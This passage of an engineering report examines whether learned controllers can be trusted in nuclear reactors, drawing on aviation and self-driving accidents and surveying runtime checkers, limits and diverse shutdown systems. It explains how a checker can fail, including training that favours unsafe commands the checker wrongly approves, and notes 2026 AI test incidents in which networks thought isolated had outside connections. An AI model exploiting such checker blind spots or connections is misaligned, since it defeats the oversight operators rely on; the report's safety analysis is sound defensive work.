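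France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. Holding the aircraft's usual nose angle and engine power would have kept it safe. Instead, one pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

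The stall warning confused the pilots further. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped although the stall had become worse, because the forward speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the measurements the warning needed. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose enough for the computers to accept the data, and the warning came back. Ignoring an implausible measurement is usually good practice, but here it made the right response look like a mistake. The automatic logic at Fukushima was likewise sensible in one situation and harmful in another.

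The autopilot disconnected as its designers intended, because it could not fly safely without a reliable airspeed. Many engineers would want a learned controller to hand over in the same way when conditions no longer resemble its training. The crew would then have to take control at the hardest moment, perhaps after months of seldom needing to. In a reactor, however, the controller can hand over to a protection system as well as to people. If its last action is to request a scram, the crew takes over a reactor that is shut down and needs cooling, which is easier to manage than one that is still at power and behaving strangely.

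Pilots can recover from a sudden handover. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings, and the crew kept control in all of them. The airline and the manufacturer had also learned from those incidents that the tubes could ice up. Air France had begun replacing them, but the aircraft that crashed still had the old type.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots knew something was wrong and tried to counter the automation for several minutes. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal surface of the tail. MCAS used data from one of the two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

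On 29 October 2018, one of those sensors on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error. MCAS reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with a switch on his control column, but five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Indonesian investigators found that this happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. The pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had not described it in their manuals.

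Each time MCAS activated, it could turn the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had planned a limit of 0.6 degrees but raised it late in development so that MCAS would also work at lower speeds. MCAS reset after every correction by the pilot, so repeated activations could turn the surface by more than 2.5 degrees in total.

The same flaw could appear in limits on a learned rod controller. Suppose a checker allows each command to add no more than 0.0005 of reactivity, but resets its count whenever an operator intervenes. If nothing counteracted them, thirteen commands at that limit would add 0.0065, which is the whole delayed neutron fraction of fresh uranium fuel. The core's feedback and the protection system would normally stop the rise well before that, but the step limit would have contributed very little.

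Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard in normal flight, two levels below "catastrophic". US rules forbid a design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe but are less strict about lesser hazards, so the rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Boeing reasoned that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds, but it did not account for the other alarms that the same faulty sensor would set off. Those alarms gave the Lion Air crew several apparent problems to solve at once.

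Feedwater controllers are non-safety equipment at most nuclear plants, so a learned one would likewise face lighter requirements than the protection system that backs it up. Lighter requirements are reasonable if the analysis of the controller's worst behaviour is right. But such an analysis can depend, as it did for the Boeing 737 MAX, on an assumption about how people will respond that nobody has tested with all the alarms sounding.

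The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit, and the crew stopped MCAS by cutting power to the tail motor. They told the maintenance staff about some of the symptoms but not this remedy, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island had not received warnings prompted by the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977.

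After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots about the cut-off switches. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used them when a sensor failed soon after take-off, but the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the tail surface back by hand. They restored the electrical supply, MCAS activated again, and everyone on board died. An off switch only helps if people can still recover from the state the automation has left. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot push harder than pilots can counter with the control column.

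### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software trained on examples identified the objects around the car, and other software predicted their movements and chose when to steer or brake. A paid driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept changing the classification. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

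This accident combines a learning problem with an ordinary design mistake. Training data may cover unusual cases badly, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, so the software's uncertainty about what she was is understandable. But it could have braked without identifying her, because any solid object crossing the lane is a reason to brake. Engineers could have designed the software to keep the record of her movement each time it changed her label. In a reactor, a diagnostic system might similarly switch between two possible faults and restart its analysis each time, even though the falling water level requires the same response in either case.

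About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at this point, to prevent violent braking in response to false alarms. The car was then travelling at about 19 metres per second and had roughly 23 metres left. If it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached her at

*v* = √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) ≈ 7 metres per second

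or about 25 kilometres an hour. Since brakes take a moment to build up force, 35 is more realistic. The actual speed was 63. Braking at once would probably not have avoided the collision, but it might have made it survivable. After the delay, the software was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gently if hard braking could no longer prevent the impact. The warning came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

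Waiting for a second alarm is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, as the invented detector showed, but only if there is enough time to wait. A one-second wait would make no difference in a slow loss of cooling, but it could use up all the time available in a fast reactivity accident.

Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled this while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. This effectively removed the interlock, and Uber expected the driver to replace it. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system working. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

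The driver was watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for failing to supervise its drivers and for doing little about the complacency that develops when automation usually works. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Experiments on automation bias had given good reason to expect some drivers to stop paying attention. Reactor crews are supervised much more closely, but a lone operator watching several unattended reactors would have a job more like the Uber driver's than like a present control room operator's.

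### A learned controller that worked

Accident reports describe only failures, so they would make any technology look dangerous. The best-documented success for reinforcement learning in a hazardous plant comes from a factory in Yokkaichi, Japan, that uses a distillation column to separate butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from similar hydrocarbons. JSR owned the factory until ENEOS Materials took it over in 2022.

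Two valves on the column control the liquid level and the use of waste heat. Conventional control had never handled them well, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes. The automation company Yokogawa trained a controller on a simulator of the plant. The controller then ran both valves for 35 days from 17 January 2022, and in that time no operator had to take over and the plant made no substandard product. Yokogawa (2022) called this a world first, and a year later Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. By then it had worked through a year in which outside temperatures varied by about 40 degrees, and had used 40 per cent less steam than the operators had.

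The companies gave it authority in steps. They first compared its commands with a year of plant records. This could reveal commands that looked foolish, but not what would have happened if the plant had followed them, because the operators had moved the valves differently. The next stage was more informative because, for six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed in the ones they accepted. At one every 15 minutes, they would have reviewed more than 17,000 recommendations.

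Even when the software controlled the plant directly, its output had fixed limits. The plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in service, and operators could switch the controller off. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) quotes Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials telling a conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." This approach was nearly the opposite of the one AECL and Uber took.

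Staff were less relaxed at first than the announcements suggest. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. It is good that the operators were watching closely and questioned what they saw. But they also felt they should ask before switching the AI off, and in a faster process asking could take too long.

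Sakura says the controller has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Almost all the evidence for this comes from the companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. A more independent source, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), confirms that the design limited the controller's output to the safe operating range and kept separate safety systems. But it predates the test, when the plan was for people to approve every command, so it can't support the later record. A manager from each company had also served on the committee that wrote the Japanese guideline for assessing such systems.

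The companies' accounts do not fully agree about how well the controller handled change. In 2023 they announced that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later interview, a new and more stable version went into use in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. These accounts could both be true if there was more than one shutdown, or if the new version was an optional improvement. If the modifications made the new version necessary, the controller is less robust than the announcement implied.

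Four good years also don't rule out rare faults. A controller that fails once in ten years on average has about a two in three chance of running for four years without a failure. The fallback may also be weaker than it was. Plant staff say they can always return to normal operation, but for these two valves that used to mean an operator adjusting them every 15 minutes, day and night, and some operators may not have done that since 2022.

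Learned controllers have been slow to spread. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several were running a gas-cleaning process at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili plant. Early results included a 10 to 15 per cent cut in the use of steam and of the chemical that absorbs the unwanted gases, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry, and suggests that this may be because the methods need so much trial and error. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) attributes the gap to the lack of a way to certify a trained controller. Yokkaichi supports the second explanation somewhat better, since the trial and error there took place in a simulator and most of the visible effort went into convincing people that the result was safe.

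The column is a fair model for some nuclear tasks, such as controlling a tank's level or feedwater during steady operation. It changes slowly, its operators know it well, and a mediocre command only wastes steam. Its record provides no evidence of how a learned controller would behave during a reactor accident.

### Where reactors differ

A modern power reactor has independent protection that the Therac-25 lacked and that Uber switched off. Those two accidents therefore make a controller that withdraws rods by mistake seem more dangerous than it would be in such a reactor. They are more relevant to small research reactors without fully separate protection, to fuel factories, and to any proposal to put machine-learning software into the protection system.

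Strict licensing is a less reliable difference between nuclear power and these other industries. Radiotherapy software had little oversight in the 1980s, and Arizona had hardly any rules for test cars. But the 737 MAX went through one of the strictest certification systems outside the nuclear industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the detailed work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand how MCAS had changed. Nuclear regulators also depend on analyses that the applicant supplies. Before the discovery at Davis-Besse, for example, the NRC accepted the plant owners' assurances about corrosion.

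The cases also differ in what happens when someone stops the machine. Switching off the Therac-25's beam ended the danger at once, and a test car is usually safe once it has braked to a halt, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. A reactor is somewhere in between, because its decay heat still has to be removed after a scram. A car's emergency brake is therefore a good comparison only for the scram itself. The refinery and the blackout are closer to the cooling that follows, since in both the equipment kept running and people had hours in which they could have prevented the disaster if they had understood the equipment's condition.

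Aviation also learns from fatal accidents faster than the nuclear industry can. The second 737 MAX crash came less than five months after the first, when airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft. Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct it. The FAA could make that estimate because it had a recent accident and a large number of similar flights. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years with only a few core meltdowns, which happened in different designs for different reasons. That is a much better record, but it gives engineers few real accidents to train or test a learned system on.

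Nuclear plants have many minor events, including scrams, stuck valves and failed sensors, and the nuclear industry collects reports of these more systematically than refineries or carmakers do. Those reports could expose a bad controller before it did serious harm, but only if they recorded what the controller commanded and what the crew did to correct it, which the Lion Air crew left out.

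## Which safeguards limit the harm from a faulty learned system?

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators state that no method exists to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and suggest that confidence in safety may have to come from the design of the surrounding system. That system needs other equipment that can block a bad command, take control away from the software, shut the reactor down or keep radioactive material in. Each safeguard stops only some failures, and a fault in one shared sensor, computer or trained model can disable several safeguards at once.

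### Limits on what the controller can do

The simplest protection is to limit how fast and how far the software can move a rod or valve, and how much reactivity it can add in total. The speed limit leaves time for heat feedback, operators and the protection system to respond. A slow movement can still go on for too long, but the limit on total reactivity applies however long it lasts.

A limit on the reactivity a learned controller can add has to cover everything the controller can move, including equipment that affects reactivity indirectly. Suppose the controller moves one small rod that can add no more than 0.00065 of reactivity, a tenth of the delayed neutron fraction of fresh uranium fuel. If it pulled the rod out suddenly and nothing counteracted this, power would jump by about 10 per cent and then take a little over a minute to double. Five such rods could together add half the delayed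 neutron fraction, which would double the power at once and then double it again within seconds, even though each rod stayed within its own limit. In a pressurised water reactor, a controller that commanded both rods and feedwater could also add reactivity by overcooling the core, which a limit on rod movement would not cover.

Designers can let the controller insert control rods quickly but withdraw them only slowly, because insertion lowers power. Most cooling equipment has no direction of adjustment that is always safe. Too little feedwater dries out the steam generators and too much overcools the reactor, so the controller needs minimum and maximum flow limits that change with the reactor's power. These limits depend on a power measurement, which can be wrong.

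The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) suggest using conventional systems to limit an AI component's inputs and outputs, so that trust rests on the wider system rather than the AI. Physical limits, such as a mechanical stop or a motor's maximum speed, are stronger still because no software update can change them, while limits inside the controller's own program are the weakest. Designers may also raise a limit on purpose, as Boeing did when it wanted its MCAS flight-control software to work at lower speeds. Reactor owners would be similarly tempted to raise limits, because a controller that can move only one weak control rod can hold power steady but can't follow large changes in demand.

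### How PUR-1 screens commands

Purdue's engineers have developed a scheme for the PUR-1 reactor that screens possible actions before the software chooses one, as Chatzidakis (2026) describes in slides for a microreactor programme review. A learned model identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or holding constant power. Fixed rules then restrict the actions the software may consider, and another learned model forecasts how the reactor would respond to each. The software scores the forecasts using fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth rather than only true or false. It excludes any action that exceeds a safety constraint and picks the highest-scoring action from the rest.

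This rule stops the software from trading safety margin for accuracy, but it works only if the forecast is right. When Theos and colleagues tested the digital twin's power predictions, the average size of the error was 9.2 per cent. If a forecast were too low by that much and the power limit were 100 per cent, an action predicted to take the reactor exactly to its limit would take it to about 110 per cent.

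The forecast also has to extend far enough ahead. Theos and colleagues designed the twin to forecast ten seconds ahead. Power that grows with a period of 100 seconds rises by about 11 per cent in that time, but by 82 per cent in a minute. Software that repeats its forecast every second can detect the continuing rise and reverse the rod, so a short horizon may be enough for small rod movements. Ten seconds would be much too short for forecasting a power reactor's xenon, which builds up over hours.

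*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes an earlier scheme that lists the available actions based on the diagnosed state of the plant, the reactor's safety limits and the limits of each component. If the software misdiagnosed a stuck-open relief valve as a faulty pressure sensor, the list might include actions that are safe in an intact plant but dangerous in one losing coolant.

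### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance adds a simple, verified checker that monitors the learned controller as it runs. In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, the checker allows each of the learned controller's commands only if it calculates that the plant would stay within its safety limits. Otherwise, a switch gives control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). In a reactor, the backup could be a PID controller that lowers the power and holds it at the lower level.

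The switch has to happen while the backup can still recover. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the conditions from which the backup can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The edge of the recovery region is the switching point. Suppose, as an invented example, that power must not exceed 108 per cent, that it can rise by 0.5 percentage points a second, and that detecting the problem and stopping the rise takes 10 seconds. The backup must take over by

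108 − (0.5 × 10) = 103 per cent

The table shows what happens if engineers set the takeover at 103 per cent but one of their assumptions is wrong.

| What is wrong | Highest power reached |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 108% |
| Power rises by 1 point a second | 113% |
| Detection and response take 20 seconds | 113% |
| The power sensor reads 2 points low | 110% |

The rate of rise depends on how much reactivity the controller can add, so the checker relies on the limits described above. The rate could also change as the fuel ages or if someone gives the controller a stronger rod. If power could rise by 1 percentage point a second, the backup would have to take over at 98 per cent, and the learned controller could never run the reactor at full power. Halving the response time to 5 seconds would bring the takeover point back to 103 per cent.

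A checker could instead measure the rate and switch whenever it predicts that power will pass 108 per cent within 10 seconds. This wouldn't require a fixed assumption about the rate, but it would be sensitive to noise. If power is steady at 100 per cent, but one reading is half a point too low and the next, a second later, is half a point too high, power will seem to be rising by 1 point a second. The checker would then predict about 110 per cent within 10 seconds and switch unnecessarily.

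To tell whether a reactor is in its recovery region, a checker has to track both the reactor's power and whether the backup has enough rod movement left to bring that power down. Shortly before the Chernobyl explosion, the reactor was far below full power but already in a dangerous state, because so few control rods were left in the core. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers must design the switching rule for each use, so a rule that works for an aircraft won't work for a reactor.

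Designers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. If the backup lowers the power to 100 per cent and returns control at once, the learned controller may repeat the same mistake, and the two could alternate for hours. Requiring an operator to approve the return would prevent this and make it more likely that someone investigates the cause.

### How well runtime assurance works

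*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) describes a control system that uses checks during operation, so engineers do not have to verify the backup controller in advance. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the system provably prevented collisions. Such a system can return at any time to the latest plan it has calculated to be safe. For a reactor, that plan would have to cover both the shutdown and the cooling afterwards.

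Evidence from reactors is more limited. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) describes a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt, with a supervisor that restricts changes in power. When power dropped by 40 per cent, the supervisor intervened to keep temperatures within their limits in the secondary loop, which carries heat away from the reactor's own coolant. A check only for high power would have missed this problem, because a drop in power looks safe. The supervisor also worked with noisy sensors, but the design still needs to be tested on a physical system.

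How well a checker protects a plant depends heavily on its model of that plant. The checker in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) looks one step ahead and changes the learned controller's command only when necessary. It relies on a proof that the backup controller can keep the system inside a safe region, but the proof applies to a neural network that approximates the system's behaviour. If the approximation is wrong about a real plant, the backup may not keep that plant safe.

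The checker also has to be running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the checker and the backup both execute correctly in every control cycle, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the checker, the backup and the complex controller share a computer and it freezes, the plant loses all three. Separate computers reduce this risk unless they depend on the same overloaded network, as the pump controllers at Browns Ferry did.

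Developers hope that a good checker will let them retrain the controller freely without repeating the safety case. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this the promise of the architecture, but argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems does not achieve it. Retraining can make a checker less effective. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one unsafe command in 1,000 when the controller's mistakes are random. If engineers then train the controller with the checker in place and reward only accurate power control, training can favour the unsafe commands that the checker approves, so the unchanged checker misses a much larger share of the unsafe commands it receives.

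### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Other software checks whether plant conditions still resemble those in the controller's training data, so that the controller can hand over before it makes a mistake. The easiest test compares each reading with its range in the training data. This catches a temperature higher than any in the data, but not an unusual combination of ordinary readings, such as low power with high coolant flow. It also can't detect a change that no sensor measures. In the long Holos-Quad test, every value the controller received could have resembled the training data while xenon was altering the reactor's response.

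PUR-1's researchers use more sensitive methods. One is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor data and usually does worse with data unlike its training examples, so a large error suggests that something has changed. Theos and colleagues also compare each measurement with the prediction of a physics-based estimator. They calculate

*g* = ν² / *S*

where ν is the difference between the measured and predicted values and *S* is the variance expected for that difference. If *g* exceeds 3.84, the software raises an alarm. The difference is then about twice its usual size, which would happen by chance in 5 per cent of normal readings.

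At one reading a second, that setting would produce three false alarms a minute, so Theos and colleagues suggest counting alarms over time to separate brief disturbances from lasting faults. If the controller handed over only when at least five readings in a block of ten raised an alarm, and the errors were independent, a false handover would happen about once every two days. But the software would then take at least five seconds to respond to a real fault. Power rising at half a point a second would gain 2.5 points during that delay, so the takeover point in the example above would have to drop from 103 to 100.5 per cent.

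A slow fault is harder to detect because the estimator continually corrects itself with new measurements. A sensor that drifts gradually may pull the prediction along with it, so the prediction and the sensor's reading never differ by much. A shortage of abnormal data can also limit the performance of detectors that learn from examples of faults, as Chatzidakis notes. Engineers can simulate more faults for training, but they can simulate only the faults that someone has thought of.

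A learned controller might also output a confidence estimate with each command. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) argues that this estimate is useful evidence but can't replace an independent check, because a model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions it wasn't trained on, and the estimate has the same blind spots as the model. The paper describes a product made by the authors' own company, which uses separate rules and physics calculations as the independent check, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. For example, the Holos-Quad controller had no information about xenon, so it could not have lowered its confidence when the xenon changed.

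### Trial running and fixed versions

Before a learned controller is allowed to operate equipment, engineers can run it alongside the existing controller, giving it live readings but no control of the plant. This can reveal timing problems, missing data and bad commands without risk to the plant. However, the trial tests only the conditions that occur while it runs. A month at full power includes no start-up, and at a reactor that refuels every 18 months, a trial has to last 18 months to cover both fresh and used fuel.

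The controller that goes into service should be the same version that engineers tested. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that earlier test results can quickly become obsolete if a system keeps adapting to new data. The remedy is to freeze the tested version, including the network's learned parameters, the code that prepares its inputs and all its settings.

But the plant keeps changing, so Theos and colleagues recommend regularly checking the system against new data and retraining it where necessary. Each retrained version needs another trial. If the new version fails, returning to the previous one isn't always safe, because the fuel may have aged since engineers trained that version.

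An owner with several reactors can also stagger the updates. If the updates are a month apart, a fault that appears within a few weeks would affect only one reactor.

### Independent sensors and networks

If a checker uses the same sensor as the controller, one false reading can cause a bad command and also keep the checker from catching it. Using several sensors can help, depending on how the software combines them. Suppose two power sensors correctly read 100 and 101 per cent, and a faulty third reads 85. The average is about 95, so a controller that uses the average and aims for 100 would raise the power by about 5 points. Using the middle value, 100, would avoid this error. This fails if two sensors drift in the same direction, which a shared calibration mistake can cause.

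Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail together. A plant can measure its power from the neutrons leaving the core, or calculate it from the water's flow rate and temperature rise. However, staff commonly adjust the neutron detectors to agree with the heat calculation. If deposits in a flow meter distort that calculation, both measurements can be wrong by the same amount.

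Learned software can estimate a missing reading from the others. This is useful for monitoring, and PUR-1's digital twin estimates temperatures and neutron levels that the reactor's sensors can't measure directly. But an estimated reading isn't an independent measurement, because an error in the real readings carries over to it.

AI test incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 showed that a misconfigured network can have outside connections even when staff assume it is isolated. Staff therefore have to test the isolation and retest it after every change to the network.

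### Separate shutdown and shared failures

If the limits and the checker both fail, the protection system should still scram the reactor. Protection systems use several channels, so that one can fail without disabling the rest. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, and that either can shut the reactor down. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails and *c* is the share of failures that affect both, the chance that both fail is

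*P* = *cp* + [(1 − *c*)*p*]²

| Relationship between the channels | Both fail about |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | Once in 1,000,000 demands |
| A tenth of failures shared | Once in 10,000 demands |
| Both run the same flawed model | Nearly once in 1,000 demands |

When both channels run the same flawed model, the second adds almost nothing, because it gives the same wrong answer as the first. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a review of digital nuclear equipment that identified software faults shared by identical copies as the main common-cause concern. The review identified diverse design as the established defence.

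Adding more copies of a system doesn't prevent the failures they share. A different kind of backup can reduce the risk more, even if it is less reliable. If two identical channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and a tenth of those failures are shared, adding a third reduces the chance of total failure by less than 1 per cent. Adding a different kind of shutdown system that fails once in 100 demands would reduce it by 99 per cent, provided its failures were independent of the channels' failures.

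Redundant safeguards can fail together, as they did at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, though no learned software was involved. On 25 February, the protection system signalled an emergency shutdown of Unit 1, but neither of its two circuit breakers opened, though either one could have released the control rods. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. Investigators found that the same mechanism had stuck in both breakers, largely because of poor maintenance. The breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same time.

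Some reactors have a second shutdown system that doesn't use control rods. Canadian CANDU reactors can drop rods into the core or inject a neutron-absorbing liquid into the heavy water around the fuel channels. Many other water-cooled reactors can pump in boron, but this usually takes minutes, so it can't stop a fast reactivity accident.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copying components gives little protection against design faults and correlated failures, which are common in learned software. It adds that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the overlap in failures. Two different networks could still make the same mistake if both were trained on the same faulty simulator. A simple circuit that compares temperature with a fixed limit has much less in common with a neural network than a second network does.

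Reliability targets give another reason to keep learned software out of the shutdown system. Bye says AI engineers speak of correct answers 94 per cent of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. It would take five fully independent systems, each wrong 6 per cent of the time, to reach that rate. Bye names diversity, analogue backup and formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) as the traditional ways to secure shutdown systems. He suggests that if a plant runs a learned system in parallel with conventional ones, the safety claim can rest on the conventional ones.

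### Passive cooling and containment

After a scram, passive cooling can remove decay heat without powered pumps by using gravity, evaporation and the tendency of hot water to rise. Decay heat from a reactor that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would boil away roughly 1,300 tonnes of water in the first three days after shutdown, so a large tank above the core can cool it for that long. The AP1000 is cooled this way, and its designers claim three days of cooling without operator action or outside power. The 22-megawatt Holos-Quad would produce only about 330 kilowatts of decay heat after an hour and 110 kilowatts after a day. A core that small may be able to lose the heat through its vessel wall.

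This protects well against software that stops a pump or closes a feedwater valve, but it doesn't replace shutdown, because the large reactor running at 10 per cent of full power would boil away the same 1,300 tonnes of water in about three hours. The EBR-II tests showed that some reactors can lower their own power when they lose cooling, but only with the control rods left where they were.

Passive cooling can also depend on a few valves. The isolation condensers at Fukushima needed no pumps, but automatic logic signalled their valves to close when the batteries failed. A learned controller should therefore have no way to close such valves or drain the tank. Advisory software can also weaken passive cooling if staff follow its advice to inspect the valves less often, because they might not find a stuck valve until they need it.

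Containment, the last physical barrier, can hold in radioactive material whatever caused the fuel to fail. But pipes and cables pass through its wall, and valves have to close many of these openings in an accident. If the software that damaged the core could also hold one of those valves open, a single fault could lead to a release, so the valves need their own sensors and signals.

Small reactors may have less protection if a learned controller fails. Many research reactors lack a strong, pressure-resistant containment because their cores hold little radioactive material. Some planned reactors rely mainly on fuel particles with tough ceramic coatings, which keep fission products in as long as the fuel stays below a certain temperature. A power controller can directly affect that temperature, so the coatings are less independent of the controller than a concrete building would be.

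### The costs of safeguards

Every safeguard can act when nothing is wrong. If a plant added five independent safeguards to its learned controller, and each shut the reactor down needlessly once in ten years, together they would cause one needless shutdown every two years. Software far from the reactor can have the same effect. In an example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, an AI system recommends less turbine maintenance, the turbine trips more often, and each trip can lead to a reactor trip that puts an extra demand on the safety systems.

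Handing over to a backup controller disrupts the plant less than a scram, but false takeovers can still be a nuisance. In the example with a takeover at 103 per cent, suppose power is steady at 100 and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. About one reading in 740 would exceed 103, so at one reading a second there would be a false takeover about every 12 minutes. Averaging the last four readings would cut this to about one every three days, even with the takeover point lowered to 102.25 to allow for the added delay. Averaging ten would cause more false takeovers than not averaging, because the takeover point would have to be lowered to 100.75 to allow for the longer delay.

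The backup can also avoid needless takeovers by sharing some information with the learned controller, as in one design that *Synergistic Simplex* describes. This probably makes the learned controller easier to work with, but it also connects two systems that are meant to be separate.

Safeguards also make the plant more complicated. Adding action rules, a forecasting model, a detector for unfamiliar conditions, a checker and a backup to a learned controller means five more pieces of software, some of them also learned. Engineers have to maintain them all and work out how they interact. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise using the simplest technology that can do the job, and warn that AI may complicate an otherwise straightforward system. If the backup controller can run the plant well enough for months, the owner has to show that the learned controller's benefits justify the added complexity.

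Safeguards may also make people less careful. Suppose a well-tested controller gives one dangerous command in ten years and the checker misses one in 100. A dangerous command then gets through about once in 1,000 years. If the developer relies on the checker and releases a less thoroughly tested controller that gives one dangerous command a year, the same checker lets one through about once in 100 years. Owners can guard against this by recording every justified takeover by the checker as a failure of the controller and investigating its cause. If they count it only as a success for the checker, they may not notice that the controller is getting worse.

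## Can testing or proof show that a learned controller is safe enough?

The conditions in which a controller could help cause an accident, such as a pump failure while a sensor is stuck, may occur only once in many years. Good performance on ordinary days is weak evidence that the controller rarely fails in those conditions, which is what the owner has to show. Testing can rule out frequent failures, and mathematical proof can cover every input to a small neural network. Neither can yet show that a large network fails as rarely as nuclear plants require of safety equipment. Developers therefore have a better chance of showing that the plant stays safe when the controller fails than that the controller won't fail.

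### How many tests are enough?

Let *p* be the chance that a controller fails on one demand, meaning one occasion when it has to respond correctly, such as the loss of a pump. If the demands are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that such a record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

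*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a controller passes all *n* tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure probability is 3/*n*. A controller with a higher failure probability would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. A single failure among the *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
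|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Above 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

In the rod-control experiment by Lee and colleagues, the model trained on 100,000 examples never missed the target power by more than 10 per cent in 2,000 runs. By this rule, the true rate of such misses could be as high as one in 670, even if a real plant only ever operated in the fault-free conditions that the researchers sampled.

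The same rule applies to time in service. After *T* years without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*T* a year. The learned controller at the Yokkaichi chemical plant is claimed to have run for four years without trouble, which would rule out only failure rates above about 0.75 a year.

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) cites two papers from 1993 that had already shown testing alone can't provide enough assurance for safety-critical software. Computing power has since removed part of the difficulty. If one simulated demand takes a minute, 100 processors can run three million in about three weeks. But the rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the demands the plant will meet, and more computing power doesn't ensure either.

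### Tests that resemble the plant

A controller that issues a command every second makes more than 31 million decisions a year, but these don't count as 31 million tests because each situation is nearly the same as the one before. A year at steady full power may include none of the demands that matter for safety.

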